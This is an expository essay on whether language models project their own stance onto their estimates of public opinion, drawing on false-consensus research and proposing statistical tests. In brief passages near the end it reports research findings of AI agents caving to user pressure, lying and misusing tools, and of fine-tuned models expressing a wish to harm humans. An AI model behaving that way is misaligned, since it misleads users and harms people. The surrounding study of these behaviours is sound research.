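# Separating a language model's own stance from its predictions of other people's views

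## A model's own stance and the opinions it attributes to others

A large language model's own stance is the answer it gives in the first person when nobody has told it to play a character, such as its reply to "Do you support a four-day working week?" An attributed opinion is what the model gives as the view of another person, group or population, often as a percentage, such as its reply to "What share of adults support a four-day working week?"

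Some pollsters and social scientists now treat the opinions a model attributes to people as a cheap substitute for surveys. This works only if the model's estimates draw on something it learned about people. Suppose a model puts public support for the four-day week at 70 percent only because the model itself supports the policy. If its developer retrained it to oppose the policy, the estimate might fall to 35 percent, although public opinion had not changed. A city council that relied on the 70 percent figure would learn nothing from it about what the public thinks.

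A model that assumes most people agree with it can seem to know what most people think. If polls have established the majority view on 100 questions and the model's own stance matches it on 80, the model will name the majority correctly on those 80. It will be wrong on the other 20, where the council most needs a separate estimate.

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models two questions about each of 4,407 short statements: "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Do you think most other people would agree with this statement?" They asked 2,046 people the same questions, each about a random 50 of the statements. The models received each question in a separate chat. On average, a model's two answers differed only about 10 percent of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for example,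 disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but predicted that most people would agree, and 12 of the 21 people who rated it agreed. Because the two answers so rarely differed, most models' predictions matched the majority view about as well as their own opinions did.

The 10 percent figure does not show why the two answers match the rest of the time, and the matches are not necessarily a failing. Any sensible respondent would answer yes to both questions for some of the statements, such as "A ball is round," and raters classed 1,602 of the 4,407 statements as matters of fact. A yes-or-no question also hides differences of degree, since a model answers "yes" whether it puts agreement at 55 percent or 95 percent.

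### What a model's own stance amounts to

A language model does not obviously have a stance at all. Developers first train it on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and at that stage it will continue a union leader's speech as readily as an employer's letter of complaint. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires modeling the people in it, including their beliefs and intentions, so the model learns to simulate many characters. In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for its opinion mostly gets the Assistant's opinion.

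Post-training can change that opinion. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, ten times each, a psychological questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. They also gave it to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The version without post-training scored within the human range on "good," "safe" and "alive," and the post-trained version scored significantly lower on all three. A model's own stance may therefore depend as much on a company's training choices as on the text the model first learned from.

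The stance a model expresses also depends on how the question is worded. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to 62 political items with their answers to paraphrases of the same items, in English, Spanish and French. The correlations were high, from 0.79 to 0.97 depending on the model and language, but some models' positions on the political scales still shifted substantially. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, cites earlier work in which survey answers depended strongly on the order and labels of the options.

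A model's answer can also depend on whether the question says "you." *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' answers about their own behavior with their answers about AI assistants in general. When asked "would you," a model would answer with a policy ("I would not," which gives a rate of exactly 0). When asked about assistants in general, the same model estimated a frequency, in one case 100. "Do you support X?" and "What share of adults support X?" differ in a similar way, so some of the gap between a model's two answers may come from the form of the question.

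None of this invalidates the tests of leakage, which need only a first-person answer that stays much the same on repetition. An experimenter can then record that answer, change it, and see whether the attributed opinion changes with it. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that repeated runs of their questionnaire on the same model varied little. They use "beliefs" only in a functional sense, in which a model has a belief insofar as treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict its behavior. Likewise, a model's "own stance" is a measured disposition, and the term does not imply that the model has convictions.

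Because a model's answers are sensitive to wording, a careful experimenter uses several phrasings and shuffles the options. The questions about the model's own view and the public's view also belong in separate conversations, as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, because a model's earlier answers can shape its later ones. Asking for the model's view and then the public's in one chat may create the link that the test is meant to detect. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that the sources of this carry-over inside the model differ across models, post-training releases and system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation).

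### The false consensus effect in people

Psychologists had earlier studied the same problem in people. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories, 80 students per story, and asked them to imagine themselves in it. In one, a shopper must decide whether to sign a release letting a supermarket use their filmed praise in a television commercial. In another, a class votes on whether to write term papers individually or in teams of three who share a grade. In a third, a driver who was correctly charged with speeding, but whose citation contains errors, must pay a $20 fine or contest it in court. The fourth story describes a referendum on funding for space exploration.

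The students first estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option, then stated which option they would take themselves. Ross and colleagues compared the estimates of students who had chosen different options.

| Story and option | Share who chose it | Average estimate by those who chose it | Average estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket: sign the release | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
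| Term paper: individual papers | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Traffic ticket: pay the fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Space program: vote for cutback | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |

In the term paper story, students who preferred individual papers thought 67.4 percent of their peers would too. Students who preferred group papers thought 45.9 percent of their peers would prefer individual papers. This 21.5-point gap is an example of the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view think it is more common than people who reject it do.

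The effect is a difference between the guesses of people who made a choice and the guesses of people who didn't, and neither group has to guess above the true figure. The students who favored individual papers showed the effect even though they guessed too low, since 80 percent of students chose them. Many summaries are therefore slightly off when they describe the effect as overestimating how many people agree with oneself.

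The effect also appeared when the choice was real. Ross and colleagues asked 80 other students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent." On average, those who agreed thought 62.2 percent of students would agree, while those who refused thought 33.0 percent would. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, describe a 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues that covered 115 tests from 23 studies and found a moderate effect overall. The size of the effect depended on whether people were asked for their own choice or their estimate first.

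What the 1977 experiment could not establish is why the gap appears. Ross and colleagues wrote that the students' choices "presumably" influenced their estimates, and then offered several other routes. People tend to know others like themselves, so their sample of humanity is lopsided. The option one would choose comes to mind more easily. The stories also leave a lot out. A student who happened to picture a friendly interviewer outside the supermarket would be more willing to sign and would also expect others to sign, in which case the imagined interviewer, and not the student's own choice, drives the estimate. (Psychologists also dispute whether using one's own choice as evidence about others is a mistake at all.)

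The experiment is also harder to run on models because it compares respondents who chose different options, and a model tends to choose the same one each time. In *People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024), GPT-4 picked individual papers 40 times out of 40 when it could choose freely in the term paper story, so the researchers assigned the choice in the prompt for their main test.

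### Why a model's two answers might agree

Suppose a model supports the four-day week and estimates that 70 percent of adults do too. One explanation is projection, in which the model's own stance causally influences the opinions it attributes to others. A model that has learned no polling data on the subject might start from its own answer and adjust it.

A common cause could produce the same pair of answers. If the training text contains far more articles for the four-day week than against it, the model could become more likely both to support the policy and to predict that it is popular, without either answer influencing the other.

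The third explanation is that the model is right. Perhaps most adults do support the policy, the model learned that from polls and news reports, and it also supports the policy itself. Models can have accurate information of this kind. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, had four models predict, for 125 countries, how willing people think their compatriots are to contribute money to climate action. The best predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, an error similar to that of statistical models, though accuracy fell in poorer and less digitally connected countries.

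These explanations can all be partly true of a single answer. A model might have learned that support for a view is near 60 percent but answer 70 because its own stance raises the estimate. A poll would reveal the 10-point error but not whether projection or a common cause produced it. To test for projection, an experimenter can change the model's own stance without changing its information about the public. The estimate should move under projection and stay the same under the other two explanations.

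Conversely, the model could adopt as its own whatever view it takes to be common or welcome. Nguyen and colleagues considered whether their models were guessing what the user wanted to hear. They tried prompts that spelled out the model's role, and concluded from the answers of several GPT models that such guessing was unlikely.

### Personas, fine-tuning and activation steering

Experimenters have three main ways to give a model a different view. The simplest is a persona, a character the model is told to play or speak for, such as a student or a Republican voter. A prompt that begins "You are a 45-year-old White man," an example from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), changes the text the model reads but not the model itself. This makes the results hard to interpret. Powdthavee and Geiger found that models reproduce the human habit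 of projecting one's own views onto others, so a model playing a character may give a biased estimate of other people's views because it correctly predicts that such a person would give one.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The developer supplies example texts or dialogues and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce similar ones. The change persists even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm humans. A fine-tune aimed at one opinion could likewise alter more of the Assistant's character than the experimenter intended.

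Activation steering changes a model's output without changing its weights. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can add a vector to them to push the output in a chosen direction. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and others in which injecting the internal features for sarcasm or secrecy made the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. Intervening on a model's internals can also have side effects. The intervention in *Written Once, Read Differently* weakened the link between a model's successive answers, but in some models it also changed the answers to questions asked on their own.

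### Where the difference matters

The most developed use of models' predictions of other people's views is simulating survey respondents. Researchers assign a model thousands of personas, collect an answer from each, and treat the combined answers as those of a real population. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026) compared two models' answers with American responses to the World Values Survey, across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Personas did not clearly improve the overall match, and they made it disproportionately worse on a small set of questions and for underrepresented groups. If a persona fails to displace the model's default answer, the survey results will partly reflect the model's defaults rather than the views of the people it is simulating.

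The alternative is to ask the model directly what other people think. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tried both methods with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. For each of twenty demographic groups, the model answered each question twenty times while posing as a member, and separately estimated the group's whole distribution of answers in one reply. The direct estimate was closer to the group's real average in 1,222 of 1,680 comparisons, and the posed answers were far too uniform. This is good evidence for asking directly, at least with that model. However, the study measured only accuracy, which a stance close to public opinion would have improved, so it does not show that the direct estimates were free of the model's own stance.

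Errors in a model's estimate of public opinion matter more when an AI system acts on it. Gong and colleagues expect such predictions to appeal to candidates and local governments that cannot afford polls, and an AI agent told to draft a budget that residents would want has to estimate what they want. Human advisers have the same weakness. Zubrod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira, which found that perceptions of public opinion among lobbyists, journalists and other unelected elites tracked their own opinions. But advisers disagree with one another, so some of their errors cancel, whereas a thousand copies of one model would probably err in the same direction.

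Polls can reveal errors in a model's predictions of what people think today. It would be much harder to detect a model substituting its own stance for people's considered judgment, meaning what they would think after gaining information, reflecting and hearing objections, because no survey can directly check such a prediction.

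## When one's own view is good evidence about other people's

In the false consensus effect, people who give different answers also give different estimates of how common each answer is. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect* (1989) that this doesn't make any of them irrational, even though the estimates can't all be right. Someone who knows little about a population has at least one piece of evidence about it, their own answer, and people with different evidence should reach different estimates.

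*A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) restates the argument with a bag of red and blue chips. One person draws a blue chip and another draws a red one. If they then gave the same estimate of the share of blue chips, they would have learned nothing from their draws. By the same reasoning, they should learn nothing from the next draw, or from any other draw up to the 100,000th. Dawes also answered the possible objection that people don't pick themselves at random from the population. He argued that a Stanford student's own choice is no less informative about Stanford students than the choice of the previous participant in the experiment.

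### How much one answer is worth

How far a single answer should move a person's estimate depends on what they already know. A Beta(a, b) distribution is a convenient way to describe their uncertainty about p, the share of people who agree with some statement. It gives each possible value of p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Its mean, a/(a + b), is the person's best estimate before they consult their own view. The sum a + b measures how much they know, roughly as if they had already heard from a + b people, a of whom agreed.

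Under Bayes's rule, hearing from one more person who agrees multiplies the weight on each value by p, which turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b). Hearing from someone who disagrees multiplies it by 1 − p and gives Beta(a, b + 1). If that one extra person is oneself, the best estimates are:

- (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) for someone who agrees
- a/(a + b + 1) for someone who disagrees

The rational gap between them is therefore 1/(a + b + 1).

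| Prior knowledge | a, b | Estimate by someone who agrees | Estimate by someone who disagrees | Rational gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (every share is equally likely) | 1, 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33 points |
| A little | 2, 2 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| A lot | 50, 50 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1 point |

The gap depends only on the sum a + b. A person with a = 3 and b = 1 starts out expecting 75 percent agreement. They should predict 80 percent if they agree themselves and 60 percent if they don't, so the gap is again 20 points.

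In three of the four stories that Ross and colleagues used in 1977, students who made opposite choices differed by 18 to 22 points in their estimates of how common a choice was. Rational people who had already heard from about four others would differ by the same amount. Four seems too few for a question about term papers, since most students would know something about their classmates' habits. But nobody measured what the students knew, so we can't conclude from the gap alone that they gave their own choices too much weight.

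Dawes also showed how using one's own answer can reduce error. Suppose three people answer two yes-or-no questions. One says yes only to the first question, and the other two say yes only to the second. Half of the six answers are yes, so people who ignored their own answers would guess that 1/2 of the group said yes to each question, with a mean squared error of 1/36. If they instead guess 5/9 where they said yes and 4/9 where they said no, the mean squared error falls to 2/81, about 11 percent lower. The guesses of the two people in the majority become more accurate, though those of the person in the minority become less so.

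Real predictions show a similar benefit, though it depends on whom people are predicting. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their graduate school peers, or their spouse. Sixty-five percent of them would have been more accurate if they had given their own positions more weight. However, 63 percent of those predicting consumers gave their own positions too much weight, compared with 16 percent of those predicting peers and 24 percent of those predicting spouses. Dawes adds that the business students in Hoch's study held views negatively related to the consumers' views, which made their own answers a poor guide.

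Dawes and Mulford (1996), in *The False Consensus Effect and Overconfidence*, also found that the more people believed a majority was like them, the better they predicted that majority's answers. As Dawes describes it, Oregon students predicted how most Berkeley students had answered a personality questionnaire. They were quite accurate when they predicted that the majority shared their own answer, but not at all accurate when they predicted that it didn't. This suggests that a person's own answer can be informative about a group they don't belong to, provided that the group is similar enough.

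### Giving one's own answer too much weight

If some projection is rational, a test for bias has to detect projection beyond the rational amount. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, proposed a test that uses many questions per person. Each person agrees or disagrees with a list of statements and estimates what percentage of people agree with each. The researchers subtract the true percentage from each estimate to get an error. They then correlate each person's errors with that person's own answers, scored 1 for agree and 0 for disagree. A positive correlation means the person overestimates support for the statements they endorse, relative to the ones they reject.

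In their example, 70 percent of moviegoers like each of film actors A and B, and 30 percent like each of C and D. Someone who likes A, B and C might estimate that 80 percent of people like each of those three and 20 percent like D. The errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 points, and they correlate with the person's own tastes at 0.66. If the same person makes more cautious estimates of 60, 60, 60 and 40 percent, the errors correlate with those tastes at −0.17. Both sets of estimates correlate perfectly with the person's own tastes, but only the first counts as overprojection.

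The measure works because a rational person's errors should roughly cancel out. In Dawes's example with three people, the three "yes" answers come with errors of +2/9, −1/9 and −1/9, which add up to zero. Researchers can compute the same correlation for a language model that answers many questions.

In their first experiment, Krueger and Clement gave 122 Brown University undergraduates 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry." The students said whether they agreed with each statement and later estimated what percentage of people would agree. Before estimating, some read a warning that people who agree with a statement usually guess too high and people who disagree usually guess too low. Some saw the true percentage after each estimate, some got both the warning and the true percentages, and the rest got neither.

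| Help given | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who disagreed | Gap | Correlation of error with own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 45.0% | 12.7 points | 0.12 |
| Warning | 55.0% | 43.0% | 12.0 points | 0.15 |
| True percentages | 54.8% | 43.9% | 10.9 points | 0.16 |
| Both | 54.8% | 45.7% | 9.1 points | 0.22 |

Neither kind of help significantly reduced the gap or the correlation. Seeing the true percentages did cut the average error in the students' estimates from about 22 points to about 19, mostly because their guesses became less extreme.

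Some of these results support Dawes. The correlation between the students' estimates and the true percentages was only 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 after the researchers controlled for the students' own answers. Without projection, the students would have had almost no idea which statements were popular. They also didn't know how typical they were, since students who tended to agree with the public projected no more than those who didn't. The true percentages came from a national sample of adults, so some of the measured bias may reflect Brown students treating themselves as ordinary Americans.

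The second experiment tested more directly whether people give their own answers special weight. Ninety-seven students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly." Those who agreed estimated on average that 65.5 percent of people would agree, and those who disagreed estimated 45.4 percent. Each student then learned the answer of another person, supposedly picked at random, and estimated again. A student's own answer moved the second estimate by 21.2 points, while the other person's answer moved it by 9.5. The initial gap of 20 points fits a prior with a + b = 4. With that prior, a rational student who knew two answers would let each move the estimate by 1/6, or about 17 points.

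In the third experiment, 222 students read about the 1977 sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20. At first, students who would have worn the sign themselves gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would not. After they imagined meeting 20 people who had all agreed, the gap was still 14.9 points. Krueger and Clement calculated that a student's own choice, as one answer among that many, should make a difference of less than 5 points.

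Another 97 students did the same task with chips from an urn in which every mix of red and blue was equally likely. After drawing one blue chip, they should have estimated that 67 percent were blue, but three quarters stayed at 50 percent. People therefore don't seem to follow Dawes's rule in general, since they made strong inferences from a sample of one only when the sample was themselves.

### Replies from experiments with money and real choices

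Economists objected that the earlier studies had not paid people for accurate estimates. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, Engelmann and Strobel (2001) had groups of 16 people make simple choices, such as whether to be paid now or a month later with 10 percent interest. In half of the rounds, each person saw the choices of four others before predicting the remaining 11. In those rounds, people gave their own choice less weight than the others' choices, the reverse of what Krueger and Clement had found.

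The effect came back when people had to do a little work to find the information. In *The False Consensus Effect: Deconstruction and Reconstruction of an Anomaly* (2004), Engelmann and Strobel put 128 people into groups of four and let each choose whether their group would play a lottery. They offered 15 euros for correctly guessing how many of 12 people in other groups had chosen the lottery. Some people first learned how many in their own group had chosen it. In seven of the nine mixed groups of this kind, where members had made different choices, those who chose the lottery guessed lower than those who didn't. Others learned only their own winnings, from which they could work out the same number. For example, someone who had chosen the lottery and ended up with 16 euros could tell that exactly one other member had chosen it. In all 10 mixed groups of this kind, those who chose the lottery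 guessed higher.

Engelmann and Strobel concluded that people fail to process information they already have, and that egocentricity is not the cause. People who had to work out the number spent less time on their guesses than those who were told it, which suggests that most never tried. But this doesn't fully explain Krueger and Clement's third experiment, in which students could see the 20 other choices. Those choices were hypothetical and the students' pay didn't depend on their estimates, so they may have had little reason to take the information seriously.

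Paying people does not always remove the bias either. In Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's *Failures in Forecasting* (2023), workers completed either five or 20 rounds of a tedious task, then said how much more of it they would do for extra pay. Other people did the same task and earned money for predicting the workers' answers. Predictors who were still fresh overestimated tired workers' willingness by about 50 percent, and tired predictors underestimated fresh workers' willingness by about 21 percent. Some of the fresh predictors' error came from not knowing how tiring the task would become. But one group, which had predicted fresh workers' answers accurately before getting tired, lowered its predictions by about 19 percent afterward. Dawes's argument can't justify that change, because the predictors' own tiredness wasn't evidence about workers who weren't tired.

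### Motivated and cognitive explanations

Psychologists have offered two kinds of explanation for why people project too much. One is motivational, that people like to think the majority agrees with them. Welborn, Gunter and colleagues, in *Neural Correlates of the False Consensus Effect*, scanned the brains of 28 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, while they estimated their peers' attitudes. Students with more activity in regions associated with reward showed more bias, and students with more activity in a region associated with regulating emotion showed less. Together these accounted for half of the variation in bias between students. This suggests a motive, but the sample was small and a correlation with brain activity doesn't establish one.

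Other evidence counts against some versions of the motivated account. Krueger and Clement found that the bias remained when they controlled for how socially desirable each statement was. If people were trying to make their own choices look normal, the effect should be larger when they choose first and estimate afterwards. Zubrod and colleagues report that the 1985 meta-analysis did not find this.

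On the cognitive account, the bias comes from what people notice and how they interpret it. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger effects on questions that left more room for interpretation. Some students may have pictured a friendly interviewer outside the supermarket, which would be an example of this. Krueger and Clement suggested that people may automatically associate being like themselves with being like most people, which would explain why warnings did so little to reduce the bias. The cognitive explanations apply more easily to language models because they don't require a wish to belong to the majority.

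### What a model's own answer is worth

Dawes's argument assumes that the person making the prediction is similar to the people being predicted. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, imagines two tourists choosing between two unfamiliar foods. A tourist who finds one more appealing can reasonably expect the other tourist to prefer it too, because the traits behind their tastes come from the same unknown distribution. A language model asked about American adults is not one of them, and its answer depends partly on how a company trained it. Its position is closer to that of Hoch's business students predicting consumers.

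A model has also usually read a great deal about the public. If it has learned the result of one good poll of 1,000 adults on the four-day week, a + b is around 1,000, and even a member of the surveyed population who knew that result should let their own view move the estimate by only 0.1 points. If a city council's model lowered its estimate from 70 to 35 percent after retraining, that 35-point change would be larger than the 33 points that would be rational for a member of the public who knew nothing else about public opinion.

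The best counterargument is that a model's stance, unlike one person's, is distilled from the writing of millions of people and may carry information about them that the model can't retrieve in any other way. Suppose no pollster has asked whether towns should ban leaf blowers before 9 a.m., but the training text contains thousands of complaints about the noise. Those complaints could make the model favor a ban even if it couldn't recall or count them when asked what percentage of people support one. Its own stance would then be a useful clue to public opinion, and ignoring it would make the model's predictions worse. Engelmann and Strobel's lottery players show that people can have useful information and fail to use it, and the same may be true of models.

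This is plausible for obscure questions, but the model's stance is useful evidence only to the extent that it correlates with public opinion. People who write online differ from the public, and post-training can move a model's stance away from the views of both groups. A model may not be able to identify which of its views came from its training text and which from its developer, just as Krueger and Clement's students could not tell whether they were typical.

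The counterargument also does not apply when a change in the model's stance gives no information about the public's views, as when a developer changes the stance by retraining. A model that has no information about why its view changed might still use the new view as evidence about other people's, and that could be reasonable given the information it has.

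## Correlations between a model's answers, its predictions and its errors

The simplest test for projection is to ask a model for its own view and for the public's view on many questions that pollsters have already asked, then check whether the two sets of answers are correlated. The test doesn't require changing the model or seeing its weights, so anyone can run it on a commercial chatbot. However, it can give both false positives and false negatives.

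### Three statistics

For each question, the researcher needs three numbers:

- s, the model's own stance from 0 to 100, such as the percentage of supportive answers it gives to the first-person question over many separate conversations
- p, the attributed opinion, meaning the percentage of the public that the model thinks supports the policy
- a, the percentage who supported the policy in a real survey of the same public, with the same wording

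The correlation of s with p shows whether the model gives higher estimates for the policies it favors. The correlation of s with the error, p − a, shows whether it overestimates support for those policies relative to the others. Krueger and Clement used this statistic to measure overprojection in students. The third statistic comes from fitting the regression p = constant + b × a + c × s. The coefficient c estimates how many points p rises for each extra point of s, among policies with the same real support.

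The figures below are invented. The three models have the same stances on five policies but estimate public support for those policies in different ways.

| Policy | Survey (a) | Own stance (s) | Well-informed model's estimate | Projecting model's estimate | Misinformed model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting at 16 | 30 | 20 | 33 | 32 | 28 |
| Congestion charge | 40 | 60 | 38 | 46 | 48 |
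| Sugar tax | 50 | 40 | 48 | 48 | 46 |
| Rent control | 60 | 50 | 58 | 56 | 54 |
| Four-day week | 70 | 80 | 73 | 68 | 74 |

| Statistic | Well-informed | Projecting | Misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of s with p | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Correlation of s with p − a | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.58 |
| Coefficient on s | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Only the projecting model uses its own stance to make its estimates. Yet the misinformed model scores highest on all three statistics.

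The well-informed model's estimates are all within 3 points of the survey results. Its stance and its estimates correlate at 0.77 only because its views resemble the public's. We should therefore expect a high correlation between s and p in any accurate model that tends to agree with the majority.

### How squeezed estimates hide projection

The projecting model has roughly accurate information about public opinion but hedges its estimates toward 50. Each estimate starts at 50, moves 60 percent of the way to the survey figure, and then adds a fifth of the distance from 50 to the model's own stance. For the four-day week, that gives 50 + 12 + 6 = 68. Hedging lowered this estimate by 8 points and projection raised it by 6, so the model slightly underestimates support for the policy it favors most. Across the five policies, the correlation between stance and error is −0.11, and a researcher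 who looked only at this number would conclude that the model doesn't project.

In general, if p = 50 + b(a − 50) + c(s − 50), the covariance of stance and error is

cov(s, p − a) = c × var(s) − (1 − b) × cov(s, a)

The first term is the effect of projection. The second is the effect of squeezing estimates towards 50, which cancels some or all of the first when the model's views resemble the public's. If the model's views tend to be opposite to the public's, cov(s, a) is negative, and a model that squeezes its estimates without projecting will show a positive correlation. The regression avoids both mistakes because b accounts for the squeezing, and in the example it gives the correct value of c, 0.20.

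Real models sometimes squeeze their estimates of opinion toward an even split. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, had GPT-4.1 simulate the participants in 29 real design preference tests, which included 78 choices between designs. They scored how evenly the votes were spread, from 0 for a unanimous choice to 1 for an even split. Real participants averaged 0.86 and simulated ones 0.93. GPT-4.1 was role-playing an audience, and asking it directly for percentages might give a different result.

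Models can also err in the opposite direction. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), four models played individual survey respondents and exaggerated the gaps between demographic groups two- to fourfold. Political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the simulated answers. So b could be above 1 if a researcher ran the test on estimates for separate groups, and the error correlation would then overstate projection for a model that shares the groups' views. Researchers therefore have to estimate b for each model and each kind of question.

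### How a common cause imitates projection

The misinformed model's stance and its prediction error have a common cause. One-sided articles about congestion charges have led it to favor a charge and to believe that 48 percent of people do, when only 40 percent do. It reports this belief faithfully, without basing its prediction on its own stance.

A little algebra shows how large this effect can be. Call the model's impression of public support k, and suppose k = a + n, where n is the error in the impression. The model reports its impression, so p = k. Its stance is s = g × k + t, where g is how strongly the stance follows the impression and t is everything else that shapes the stance, such as post-training. If a, n and t are unrelated to one another, the regression coefficient on s will be

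c = g × var(n) / (g² × var(n) + var(t))

Among policies with the same real support, p varies only because of n, and s tends to be high when n is high. With g = 1 and standard deviations of 10 points for n and 20 points for t, the coefficient is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, the same as for the projecting model, even though this model doesn't project at all.

The coefficient falls to zero if the model has learned the poll results perfectly or if its stance doesn't depend on its impression. It also shrinks as t varies more. A model whose developer changed many of its views in post-training may therefore suit this test better than one whose views still follow its training text, as long as post-training didn't also change its estimates directly.

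Errors in the survey have a similar effect. Suppose a model predicts public opinion more accurately than a small poll measures it, and its own stance partly follows public opinion. Because the regression controls for the poll result and not public opinion itself, s then helps explain p even without projection. In the data from Nguyen and colleagues, an average of 23 people rated each statement, which leaves a standard error of about 10 points when a statement divides people evenly.

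Adding other models' estimates to the regression would partly solve this. It would control for mistaken impressions that many models share, but not for those specific to one model. Only intervening on the model's stance can rule those out.

The test is still useful because the direction of the bias is usually known. If a model's stance tends to follow its impression of the public, a common cause raises the coefficient. A coefficient close to zero over several hundred questions would then be fairly good evidence that the model projects little. The evidence would be weaker if the stance answers were unstable, since noise in s also pulls the coefficient towards zero.

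### The nearest published results

A search found no 2025 or 2026 studies that report any of these statistics, question by question, for both a model's first-person answers and its predictions of public opinion. The closest is the study by Nguyen and colleagues, who scored 35 models' own answers and predictions by how often each matched the human majority's view.

| Model | Own answers that match the majority | Predictions that match the majority |
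|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 78.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4% | 77.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.7% | 84.0% |

For 23 of the 35 models, the predictions matched the majority more often than the model's own answers did. GPT-3.5 was an exception, and its own answers were a better guide to what most people thought. GPT-5's own answers matched the majority less often than GPT-3.5's, but its predictions matched it more often.

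These percentages also limit how closely GPT-5's predictions can have followed its own answers. When a model answers yes to one question and no to the other, exactly one of the answers matches the majority. GPT-5's two answers must therefore have differed on at least 7.7 percent of the statements. If they differed on 10 percent, the average across all the models, the prediction was right in almost nine out of ten of those cases. On the same assumption, the prediction was also wrong for about two thirds of the 28.1 percent of statements on which GPT-5's own answer did not match the majority. Projection could explain these shared errors, and so could a mistaken impression that shaped both answers.

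The models answered the two questions differently more often on some political statements. Fourteen of the 35 did so on whether governments should offer illegal immigrants a path to citizenship, and 14 did so on supporting abortion rights. Nguyen and colleagues published their data, so another researcher could calculate the regression coefficient. The results would be rough, because most models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 and the second question asked only whether most people would agree, not how many.

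*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) shows a much wider gap between a model's stance and its predictions. Six models read about a person who witnesses a crime by someone they may know, and answered "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?" The models almost always answered that reporting was right, and their own decisions were close to this. They predicted that people would report far less often, especially when the offender was a friend or relative.

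These models clearly don't assume that people behave as they would. Their predictions could still depend on their own stance, since subtracting 40 points from every prediction would leave all three statistics unchanged. In the answers to all three questions, more serious crimes raised the rate of reporting and closer relationships lowered it. These common causes would probably make a model's decisions and predictions correlate across situations even if neither affected the other. Calculating the other two statistics would require data on how often real witnesses report, but the study has only a pilot in which four people judged whether 80 of the cases should be reported.

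Another approach is to ask several models the same question, so that the true answer is the same for all of them. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models how likely travelers were to choose each of 300 airports. Answers differed more between Llama models of different sizes than within a single model when the prompt described a different traveler or situation. The preferences a model attributes to travelers must therefore depend partly on the model, not only on the facts about travelers. The model's own preferences might be the cause, but the study didn't measure these, and models of different sizes can also differ in what they know.

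Powdthavee and Geiger examined how their models' estimates depended on facts about each country, such as its people's actual willingness to pay for climate action, but not how the estimates depended on the models' own stances.

### Answers about oneself and about AI agents in general

*Strangers to Themselves* reports a similar study, with AI agents in place of other people. It used nine tests of behavior such as giving in to pressure, lying and misusing tools, each covering a range of situations. In one test, a user pushes back on a correct exam answer, and the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned it in each exam subject. They then asked the model to predict its own rate for each situation, or the rate for "capable AI agents in general." The model saw only a description of the situation in one version and the exact test questions in another.

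A model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behavior at least as well as its answers about itself did. With the exact questions, predictions about agents in general correlated with the model's real behavior at 0.28 and predictions about itself at 0.24, but the difference was not significant. With only a description, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.04. A model's answers about itself also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behavior (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

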